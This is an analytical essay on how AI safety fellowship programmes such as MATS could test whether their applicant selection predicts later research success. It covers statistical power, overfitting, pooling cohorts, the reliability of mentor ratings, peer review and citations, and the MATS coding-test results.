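Some programmes say they want to find the people likely to have the most impact. In a retrospective on its summer 2023 cohort, MATS wrote that it believed applicants' expected impact was long-tailed, with most of it coming from the most promising scholars. A commenter suggested that the top one to five of the 60 scholars might account for most of the impact. A member of the MATS team found that plausible and said the team wanted to investigate.

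Small cohorts make it very hard to test whether a new selection method finds more exceptional researchers. If 2% of fellows chosen by the old method and 4% of those chosen by the new one turn out to be exceptional, two cohorts of 120 would contain 2.4 and 4.8 exceptional people on average. Nearly one time in four, the new method's cohort would have no more exceptional people than the old method's. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would take about 1,140 fellows per method, or more than nine cohorts each.

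Mentor ratings are too coarse to replace measures of impact here. In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors how strongly they supported continuing the research, and they gave 46% of the projects (about 28) a 9 or 10 out of 10. The ratings can't show which five of these, if any, will matter most.

The skew also affects which selection mistakes matter most. MATS said in the same retrospective that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time was the limiting factor. But if a handful of people produce most of the value, rejecting one of them does far more harm than admitting a weak fellow. The policy makes sense only if reviewers can recognise exceptional applicants and so rarely reject them, and outcomes from a few cohorts can't confirm that.

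### Testing many things at once

Programmes usually have several predictors, such as grades, references, publications and test results, which they can combine in one regression. They then judge the regression by *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that it accounts for. Adding any predictor, even a random one, raises *R*² because the regression picks the weights that best fit the people in the data, which statisticians call overfitting.

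With *k* predictors that have nothing to do with the outcome and *n* people, the expected *R*² is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

A regression on a small cohort can appear to explain outcomes even when its predictors are useless. Once it has matched the average of *n* outcomes, *n* − 1 independent differences remain, and each useless predictor explains one of them by chance, or 1/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average. With *n* − 1 predictors, the fit is perfect even if they are all useless. With nine useless predictors and 55 fellows, about the size of some of MATS's regressions, the expected *R*² is 9/54, or 17%. With 20 fellows it would be 47%.

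A standard adjustment removes the expected flattery:

adjusted *R*² = 1 − (1 − *R*²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

An *R*² of 0.25 from nine predictors and 55 fellows falls to 1 − 0.75 × 54/45 = 0.10 after adjusting for the number of predictors. Even 0.10 overstates how well the equation would predict next year's outcomes, because the programme would be using weights estimated from a small group. If all nine predictors were useless, the equation's squared errors on the next cohort would be about 20% larger on average than those from predicting the average outcome for everyone.

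Overfitting also affects other measures of accuracy, such as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for four cohorts, in groups of 21 to 87 fellows. MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, and warns that AUCs on new fellows would be lower. For the group of 21, the uncertainty interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97.

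A programme can guard against overfitting by testing a model on people whose data were not used to build it. It can fit the weights on one cohort and check them on the next, or fix the weights before any outcomes arrive. MATS had to choose the weights in its composite before the summer 2026 fellows had done any work, so comparing the composite with their outcomes will test one score with no fitted weights. Overfitting won't be a problem unless MATS then adjusts the weights and reports the improved fit.

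Testing predictors one at a time can be similarly misleading. A useless predictor has a 5% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. If a programme tests 20 independent useless predictors, the chance that at least one looks real is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction, a simple fix, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 predictors is tested at 0.25%. This makes a real but modest predictor even harder to detect.

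MATS ran 31 analyses of its selection process without an overall correction of this kind. It relies on findings recurring across cohorts and cautions readers against making too much of a result from just one. This guards well against flukes, since a useless predictor will reach significance in the same direction in two successive cohorts only about once in 800 tries. But a score with a real correlation of 0.117 among the fellows will do so in two cohorts of 120 only about 6% of the time. A programme that wants to keep weak but genuine signals should combine the data from its cohorts instead of requiring significance in each one.

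### Pooling cohorts when everything keeps changing

Combining cohorts works best when the test, the applicants and the work are similar across cohorts. MATS's coding test is about as good a case as the field offers. Applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 all took the same test, supplied by CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between test scores and mentors' ratings. Chance could produce differences this large even if the true correlation had stayed the same. Weighting each correlation by its cohort's *n* − 3 gives −0.09 for all 198 fellows, with an interval from about −0.23 to 0.06, a little over half the width of the interval for any single cohort. However, pooling reduces only sampling error. MATS had admitted all 198 fellows, so range restriction and compensatory selection could have distorted all three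 correlations.

The next cohort, 10.0, isn't directly comparable with earlier ones because MATS gave its applicants a custom coding test and completed the switch to central review that it had begun in 9.0. One of the scores that MATS gives fellows during the programme averaged 78.3 in cohort 7.0 and 79.8 in 8.0, then 2.8 in 9.0 because the rubric had changed. Converting each cohort's scores to percentiles puts them on the same scale, but it also erases any real difference between cohorts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* treats each cohort separately because MATS recorded different information about applicants each time.

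The number of applicants has changed as well. MATS had 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and about 2,200 applicants for cohort 10.0. If the share admitted falls, range restriction gets stronger, so a programme that averages correlations across such cohorts mixes changes in selectivity with differences in how well the test works.

Language models have also changed what a written answer measures. In summer 2026, 393 applicants took an optional test of research judgement, and MATS labelled 24 of them as having cheated with AI tools. Those 24 averaged 64.2 points, while the 55 applicants in the top tier averaged 64.4, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Mentors ranked only three of the 24. But nobody can adjust scores for cheating that goes unnoticed, so a high score now is not the same evidence as a high score from a year when few applicants could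 get such help.

Even a perfectly stable test would have to predict success in work that is changing. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They said automation was raising the bar for human contribution, and that experienced engineers spot and correct bad code written by AI while junior ones often accept it. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and it hadn't formally checked how well a similar report from 2024 held up. But if the interviewees are right, a programme that takes two and a half years to accumulate 570 fellows may end up with a precise estimate of how well its test predicts success in a job that has since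 changed.

### Partial pooling and prior information

A programme doesn't have to choose between treating each cohort alone and treating all cohorts as one. Partial pooling, which statisticians carry out with hierarchical models, assumes that each cohort has its own true correlation and that these vary around a common average. It pulls each cohort's estimate towards that average, and pulls small cohorts hardest because their own figures are the least trustworthy. The weight on a cohort's own result is

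weight = τ² / (τ² + 1/(*n* − 3))

where τ, the Greek letter tau, is the standard deviation of the true correlations across cohorts, on Fisher's scale. The example below uses three invented cohorts and sets τ to 0.10.

| Fellows | Observed correlation | Weight on own result | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 | 21% | 0.26 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.15 |
| 120 | 0.20 | 54% | 0.20 |

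From the first cohort alone, we would conclude that the score is excellent, and from the second, that it is nearly worthless. Pooling all the data would give 0.19 for each and hide any real difference. Partial pooling leaves some difference between them, but far less than in the raw figures. When researchers applied partial pooling to American law-school admissions, each school's equation was steadier from year to year and predicted students' performance more accurately than one fitted to that school's data alone.

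How far to pool the cohorts' estimates depends on τ, the standard deviation of true validity between cohorts, which three cohorts are too few to estimate precisely. If τ were zero, all the cohorts would share one estimate, and if it were very large, each would keep its own. Hiring research offers some guidance. For more than 50 years, most personnel psychologists believed that a test's validity depended on the workplace, because studies in different workplaces disagreed. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (*Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, 1993) re-analysed a large database of ability-test studies and attributed 82% of the disagreement to sampling error and other statistical artefacts. They put the remaining standard deviation at 0.106 and argued that the true figure was close to zero, since they couldn't correct for every artefact.

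That supports limited pooling. The studies concerned ability tests in ordinary jobs, and an AI safety programme changes its tests, its mentors and its definition of good work much faster than most employers do. Sackett and colleagues stress that the validity of each selection method they reviewed varies considerably between settings. A τ of 0.10 is a sensible starting value for cohorts that took the same test, and a programme should try larger values for cohorts that didn't.

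A programme can also use older results as prior information, meaning evidence it had before seeing the new data. *Bayesian meta-analysis of correlation coefficients through power prior* (2014) applies to correlations a technique that gives older studies reduced weight, rather than full weight or none. Suppose that 240 earlier fellows took an old test whose correlation with ratings was 0.25, and that a new cohort of 60 took a revised test whose correlation was 0.05.

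| Weight on the earlier fellows | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | −0.21 to 0.30 |
| One quarter | 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Full | 0.21 | 0.10 to 0.32 |

The discount reflects a judgement about how similar the two tests are, and here it determines whether the interval excludes zero. A programme should therefore set the discount before seeing the new results and publish estimates under several values.

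Programmes with no history could borrow a prior from hiring research, but that research applies poorly to newcomers. Sackett and colleagues found the highest validities for job-specific methods, such as structured interviews, work samples and tests of job knowledge. They add that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level hiring, where people learn the skills after they start. They also couldn't tell from existing studies whether structured interviews work as well for inexperienced candidates as for experienced ones.

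## The lack of an agreed measure of research quality

The calculations so far have assumed that a programme can measure a fellow's later success directly. In practice, it has to choose among four imperfect measures: a mentor's rating, papers and their citations, a job in AI safety, or an expert's opinion of the work. These become available at different times and have different flaws, and researchers who have compared such measures have mostly found weak agreement.

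### How an unreliable measure weakens a correlation

Suppose that a rating equals the true quality of someone's work plus an error unrelated to both that quality and the selection score. The reliability of the rating is the share of its variance that comes from quality. If two people rate the same work and their errors are unrelated, their ratings share only quality, so the correlation between the ratings equals the reliability. Researchers usually estimate reliability this way.

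The errors spread the ratings out without relating them any more closely to the selection score, which weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the ratings have a reliability of 0.50 and a standard deviation √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of quality. A selection score with a true validity of 0.30 will then appear to have a validity of 0.30 / 1.41 ≈ 0.21. The last column below gives the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, before accounting for range restriction.

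| Reliability of the outcome measure | A true 0.30 appears as | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.65 | 0.24 | 130 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 170 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 870 |

The correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee is about 0.50 in older reviews of workplace research and nearer 0.65 in more recent work. Range restriction adds to the problem. Detecting a true validity of 0.30 after admitting the top 5.5% of applicants takes about 570 fellows if the outcome measure is perfect, and about 1,140 if its reliability is 0.50.

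The formula accounts for only random error. If raters tend to overrate people with high selection scores, perhaps because they have seen the scores, the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

### Mentors' ratings

A mentor's rating is available as soon as the programme ends, and it comes from someone who has watched the fellow work for weeks. MATS asks mentors to rate each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment" (commitment to the programme's aims). MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the ratings that accounts for the most variation between fellows. If the four ratings were unrelated, that combination would account for about a quarter of the variation. In four cohorts it accounted for 60% to 69%, which implies a typical correlation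 of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings.

MATS calls this correlation between ratings a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person colours every rating. But the ratings would also correlate if fellows who were good at one thing really were good at the others. A halo effect is somewhat more likely because compensatory selection should weaken any real link between these strengths among the people admitted. A programme could test this by having two people rate each fellow. If one rater's score for research execution predicts the other's score for mission alignment about as well as it predicts the first rater's own, the fellows differ in overall quality. If the correlation disappears across raters, it came from the halo effect.

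*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* analysed two large samples in which people in different positions rated the same employees. General performance explained much less of the variation in ratings than researchers had believed, and the raters' positions explained much more. Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) argue that such differences are more than halo bias, because people in different positions see someone's work from different perspectives. A mentor and a programme manager might therefore disagree about a fellow even if both judge carefully.

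Mentors also differ in how harshly they mark. MATS has almost as many mentors as fellows, so a typical mentor rates only one or two people, and it is hard to tell a harsh mentor from a weak fellow. MATS reports average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in four cohorts, and the middle half of fellows in each cohort spans only 1.2 to 1.7 points. A mentor who marks one point low can therefore drop a fellow below much of the cohort. When more than one person evaluates a fellow, MATS averages their ratings. Comparing the ratings first would give a direct estimate of their reliability.

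MATS has a second measure from the programme itself, which is reviewers' scores of the research plans that fellows write. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the plan scores correlated with the mentors' ratings at 0.23 among 72 fellows in cohort 7.0, 0.11 among 98 in cohort 8.0 and 0.06 among 86 in cohort 9.0. The average weighted by cohort size is 0.13, with an interval from about 0.00 to 0.25. The plan scores were practically unrelated to later publications, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

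Unreliable measurement could explain part of the weak correlation (0.13) between the plan scores and the mentors' ratings. If each had a reliability of 0.50, the true correlation would be 0.13 / √(0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.26, which is still low for two measures of the same thing. MATS suggests that reviewers and mentors may value different qualities, and it treats the mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure. The figures don't support that preference, because a weak correlation doesn't show which measure is better.

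### Papers and citations

Publications are public and are judged by people outside the programme, but they take time to appear. MATS found at least one publication for 62% of the fellows whose last cohort was 6.0, who had about two years to publish, but for 14% of those in 9.0, who had about six months. Comparing the two cohorts today would mostly measure elapsed time. Many papers, including those from LASR Labs, have several authors, so a publication is weak evidence of what one fellow contributed.

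Publication is a more reliable sign of research quality when reviewers judge papers consistently. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested this consistency twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs, and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, which the organisers ran without telling the committees.

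| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the two committees' scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee would have given 29 papers a talk or other highlighted slot and the other would have given 25, but only three papers were on both lists. When the chairs asked about papers the committees had disagreed on, committee members called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers.

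An accept-or-reject decision is a cruder measure than a score. From the 2021 counts, the correlation between the two committees' decisions was about 0.35. A programme that counted acceptance at one such conference as success would measure a true validity of 0.30 as about 0.18 (0.30 × √0.35). Authors can resubmit rejected papers, which reduces the effect of luck if the programme waits long enough. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues.

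Papers on AI safety have had similarly uneven receptions. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports that three reviewers gave a paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, scores of 3, 5 and 9. A preprint server twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise late in its training. An updated version received a highlighted slot at ICLR, another leading conference.

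Citation counts correlate only weakly with reviewers' scores. Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the logarithm of their citation counts seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 (standard error 0.05) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out strong ones.

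Range restriction explains part of this difference, since accepted papers have a narrower spread of scores. If the same linear relationship between scores and citations held for every submission, and committees accepted strictly by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.30 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, which is modest evidence that reviewers judge strong papers less well.

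Later work on accepted NeurIPS papers found similarly weak relations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports correlations between review scores and citation rate of 0.09 for 2021 and 2022 and 0.10 for 2023, each based on more than 2,000 papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found higher correlations at ICLR, 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. It also cites an analysis of ICLR 2020 that found only 0.17 and 0.22, so the higher figures may not hold for other samples.

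Citations are themselves a doubtful standard. Papers in popular areas are cited more whatever their quality, and citation counts don't show whether a company or government used the work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found a correlation of −0.003 between ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and a citation-based measure of how far each paper disrupted later work. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that authors' rankings of their submissions to ICML 2023, another leading conference, predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. But Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors who ranked the same joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

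### Jobs in AI safety

A job is the easiest outcome to check, because many people list their employer publicly. It shows that an employer valued the person and that they stayed in the field. However, the number of jobs depends on organisations' hiring budgets, and a yes-or-no record counts a junior assistant the same as the founder of a research group. Employers also read many of the same references and CVs that the programme read, so their decisions can repeat its mistakes. Surveys can also be biased, and MATS warns that its alumni survey is opt-in and over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

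Assessing researchers at a single date can also give the wrong impression of their careers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports Beth Barnes's account that an AI lab had discussed firing her and that managers had twice chosen not to keep working with her. She later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. A programme that had recorded her employment at one of those low points would have classed her as a failure.

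Ryan Kidd, a leader of MATS, said in an online discussion of how to evaluate such programmes that the outputs he considers most impactful typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. He listed new research organisations, leading roles in existing ones and research that defines a field. MATS may have selected three more cohorts by the time these outputs appear from one.

### Experts' judgement of the work

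Programmes could instead ask experienced researchers to read and judge the work. The closest test of how well such judges agree in AI safety is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which Anthropic published to measure how well AI models can assess research proposals. That required first finding out how far people agreed.

The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to participants in Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated the proposals. The study's researchers settled on 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in all. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience served as judges, four to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and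 each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% of 123 comparisons | 46% of 114 |
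| Medium | 49% of 171 | 42% of 174 |
| Strong | 59% of 76 | 68% of 65 |
| Any | 53% of 370 | 49% of 353 |

The initial preferences agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only among strong-confidence judgements, from 59% to 68%, and these made up fewer than one in five of the comparisons after discussion. With so few comparisons, chance alone could produce a nine-point rise, so the evidence for the discussion stage is weak.

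For their final test set, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most 10 pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The preferences agreed with other researchers' scores 77% of the time, based on 85 pairs. Selecting pairs this way is reasonable for testing AI models, but a fellowship can't leave out fellows whose work judges disagree about. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the AI models on this set, at 60%, and the others scored within the range that chance could explain.

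A standard formula relates these percentages to reliability. If two raters' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the chance that they prefer the same item in a pair is

agreement = ½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the arcsine in radians. Agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, 68% to 0.54 and 77% to 0.75. The scores ran only from 1 to 5, so these conversions are rough. A reliability of 0.09 would make a true validity of 0.30 look like 0.09.

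The 53% figure probably understates how well experts could judge fellows' work. The three proposals for each question came from one model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so they may have been close in quality, and raters disagree most about things that are nearly equal. TASTE also rates proposals, not people or finished research, which has results a judge can look at. Some judges were also assessing areas outside their expertise.

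Recordings of the discussions show why the judges disagreed. In 28% of cases, one judge had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal should answer the question. More careful writing and reading could prevent much of this. In 23%, the judges had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 9%, one judge did not know about earlier work, and the remaining 19% had other causes.

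A senior AI safety researcher listed 60 newcomers they had met before 2021, recalled how promising each had first seemed, and rated how promising each seemed at the time of the exercise. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports that the average change was 0.05 points on a 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large given that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher later rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Hindsight may have altered the first ratings, because the researcher was recalling them years later.

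### When admission affects the outcome

Psychologists call an outcome measure contaminated when something connected to selection, other than the person's performance, affects it. Admission to a fellowship provides a mentor who can write references, colleagues who become co-authors, and a CV entry that employers recognise. If a programme compares jobs among its fellows and the people it rejected, part of the difference will reflect these advantages. They count as real benefits when estimating the programme's effect, but they make the selection score look more accurate at identifying better researchers than it was.

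Contamination can also occur among fellows. If the applicants with the highest scores go to the best-known mentors, those applicants may get better jobs through their mentors' contacts, and the score will appear to have predicted their success.

Mentors' ratings can be contaminated by the selection decision, because mentors rate people they chose. A mentor who ranked an applicant first may see that person's work more favourably or spend more time helping them. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* includes Barnes's account of managing people on work trials. She felt that their performance depended heavily on circumstances such as whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them.

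Suppose a selection score has no relation to the quality of fellows' work, but among fellows it has a correlation of 0.5 with the mentor's first impression. If an extra standard deviation of first impression raises the later rating by 0.3 standard deviations, the score and the rating will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Range restriction would reduce a true validity of 0.30 to 0.117 among the top 5.5% of applicants, so the useless score would look better than the useful one.

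### Disagreement about what counts as useful research

AI safety researchers disagree about which work makes AI safer, so better measurement wouldn't settle every dispute about research quality. Some consider much of their colleagues' work useless or even harmful. Kidd gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Supporters point out that it makes models follow people's wishes more closely. Critics reply that it made AI products more useful and so may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether a fellow who improved the technique had succeeded.

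Kidd argued more broadly that most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Nobody can observe that reduction in the near term, and he warned that near-term substitutes for it might be highly misleading. He concluded that evaluating a programme takes deep knowledge of AI safety as well as skill in statistics.

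Papers and jobs can't show how much a fellow has reduced existential risk. But programmes already use predictions of research ability to decide whom to admit, so they can at least check whether those predictions come true. A score that fails to predict who does competent research is unlikely to predict who reduces existential risk. Even a score that does predict competence might favour the wrong research directions.

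Raters who share an outlook can hide the lack of an agreed measure. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. If a programme drew all its judges from one school of thought, their ratings could be highly reliable but mostly reflect whether a fellow belonged to that school.

### Panels, several measures and advance commitments

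One remedy is a panel of experts who rate each fellow's final work without knowing the selection score or the mentor's opinion. Kidd himself raised the possibility of a panel assessing what fellows produce by the end of the programme. Averaging several independent raters cancels part of their errors. If two raters' scores have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

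reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If individual raters' scores correlate at *r* = 0.50, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75. With the correlation of 0.09 implied by the initial judgements in TASTE, a programme would need about ten raters to reach a reliability of 0.50. If three experts each spent an hour per report on 120 reports, the rating would take 360 hours, and experts already have little time to spare.

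The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average of several ratings will be, but only if the raters' errors are independent. Cortes and Lawrence studied the 2014 NeurIPS conference, where two committees reviewed some of the same papers. They estimated that about half the variation in individual reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harshly each one marked, was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. That implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers and, by the formula, 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The two committees' scores had a correlation of only 0.55, possibly because discussion within each committee led reviewers to adopt one another's errors. A panel should therefore record individual ratings before its members talk.

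A panel that doesn't know who mentored a fellow can't favour the mentor's choices, but its ratings will still reflect any help the mentor gave with the work. In a small field, panellists may also recognise whose work they are reading. Baig and colleagues recommend having researchers judge proposals in their own narrow areas, which should reduce misreadings but makes the judges more likely to share assumptions. Choosing panellists from different schools of thought and reporting each school's ratings separately would show whether a selection score predicts success only by one school's standard.

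Using several measures helps for a similar reason, since a lenient mentor, an unlucky paper and a weak job market are separate sources of error. Combining the measures into one number makes sense only if they measure the same thing. The correlation of 0.13 between plan scores and mentors' ratings suggests that MATS shouldn't assume they do, so reporting each measure separately is safer. Cortes and Lawrence propose replacing the single score that conference reviewers give with scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, combined by an agreed formula. The halo in mentors' ratings suggests that one person's scores for these four qualities may not be independent, so a programme that wanted separate measures would do better to assign them to different people.

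Extra measures bring back the problem of multiple testing. A useless selection score tested against four outcomes at two dates each has about a 34% chance of appearing to predict at least one result, treating the tests as independent. To prevent this, a programme can publish its main outcome, when it will measure it and how it will analyse it before the cohort starts, and ask someone who doesn't know the selection scores to record the outcomes. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, says it fixed its measures before its alumni survey, though not before its cohorts began.

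An advance commitment shouldn't rule out later reassessment. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years to compare reviewers' scores with citations. A programme that keeps its fellows' reports and original ratings can ask a new panel to read the reports once researchers know more about which directions worked.

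## Studies of admitted fellows

Most programmes that have checked their own selection have used only the people they admitted and the outcomes they had already recorded. The most detailed check is the May 2026 analysis of MATS's admissions, a set of short reports on a separate website. The reports have no named author, but they draw on applicants' scores and mentors' ratings that only MATS holds, so they almost certainly come from inside the organisation. MATS's page about its application process doesn't mention them, and nobody outside can check the figures. The notes to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* refer to a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so someone probably used an AI system for part of the work. Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and the tables deserve more trust.

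### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

For the three cohorts that shared the CodeSignal test, MATS compared applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and, among the fellows, with the average of the mentors' four ratings.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
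| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 |

MATS recorded a score of zero for anyone it caught cheating, which will have raised the AUCs slightly if it then rejected most of them. Pooling the last column gives the correlation of about −0.09 for 198 fellows.

MATS calls this the "CodeSignal paradox" and advises dropping the test or giving it less weight. At least four things could produce the pattern: the test might have no validity, range restriction might hide its validity, the selectors might have relied on it too much, or the mentors' ratings might be too unreliable to show anything.

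Range restriction explains very little. The AUCs measure how closely admission followed the test. Suppose the selectors formed an overall impression of each applicant and admitted the top 12%, as in cohort 7.0. Suppose also that impressions and test scores follow bell curves. An AUC of 0.71 then implies a correlation of about 0.40 between the test and the impression. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for cohort 8.0 and 0.54 for cohort 9.0. With correlations this low, the spread of test scores among admitted fellows is 0.87 to 0.94 of the spread among applicants. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.26 to 0.28 among admitted fellows, and range restriction can't turn a positive correlation negative.

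Compensatory selection can. If *V* is the validity of the selectors' overall impression, meaning its correlation with later ratings among all applicants, then admission lowers the covariance between the test and the ratings by

0.44 × *V* × 0.83

Here 0.44 is the average correlation between the test and the impression across the three cohorts, and 0.83 is the share of the variance in impressions that admission removed. *V* is unknown, so the table includes three possible values. In the third column, the "right weight" means that someone who already knew the overall impression would learn nothing more about the later rating from the test.

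| *V* | Correlation among fellows if the test is useless | Correlation among fellows if the test got the right weight | True validity implied by the observed −0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.16) |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.07 | 0.19 (0.09 to 0.30) |

If the selectors had weighted the test perfectly, the correlation among fellows would have been between 0.03 and 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 198. MATS would therefore have found its paradox even with an ideal selection process. The observed correlation of −0.09 is 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors below those values, which is modest evidence that the selectors gave the test too much weight.

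The test might also have no validity. If *V* is 0.3, the implied validity is 0.03 and MATS would lose almost nothing by dropping the test. The test is worth having if *V* is 0.7, because its validity is then about 0.19. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that coding scores have some predictive value. In *Does Better Information Reduce Gender Discrimination in the Technology Industry?*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2023) analysed 60,000 mock interviews on a platform for software engineers and report that an automated measure of performance predicted later labour-market outcomes. However, success in the job market for engineers is very different from doing good safety research.

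Unreliable ratings shrink correlations with them towards zero. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.50, a validity of 0.11 against the ratings corresponds to about 0.15 against the quality of the work itself. Correcting for unreliability enlarges a small validity, but unreliability can't explain a negative correlation. The ratings aren't pure noise, because reviewers' scores of the same fellows' applications predicted them. Standardised mentor evaluations, one of six recommendations MATS has made to the field, would still help here.

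The separate ratings are more informative than their average.

| What the mentors rated | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Knowledge of AI safety | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

MATS describes these correlations as small and inconsistent, but the one for mission alignment is negative in all three cohorts. Its pooled interval runs from −0.38 to −0.11 and still excludes zero after a correction for testing four ratings. Coding skill seems unlikely to make someone less committed to AI safety. A trade-off at admission would explain the correlation, because a mentor might take a weaker coder who cared a great deal about safety, or an excellent coder who cared less. Good coders in the whole applicant pool may also tend to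 know less about safety, perhaps because more of them come from industry.

MATS could distinguish between these explanations with data it already has, because reviewers scored applicants for AI safety motivation in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. If coding scores are unrelated to motivation scores among all applicants but negatively related among the admitted, the trade-off produced the pattern.

When MATS put the coding score into a regression with education, experience and the reviewers' scores, its coefficient was still small or negative, which is further evidence against the test. A regression removes the distortion caused by selection on any criterion it includes, so compensatory selection on those criteria can't fully explain the result. But the mentors also chose fellows on impressions that nobody recorded, and the regressions had only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort.

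The data support giving the coding test less weight but not dropping it, since a modestly valid test given too much weight would produce the same figures as a useless test given slightly less weight. The model behind the table is also rough because it treats admission as a single cut, whereas dozens of streams each made their own choices.

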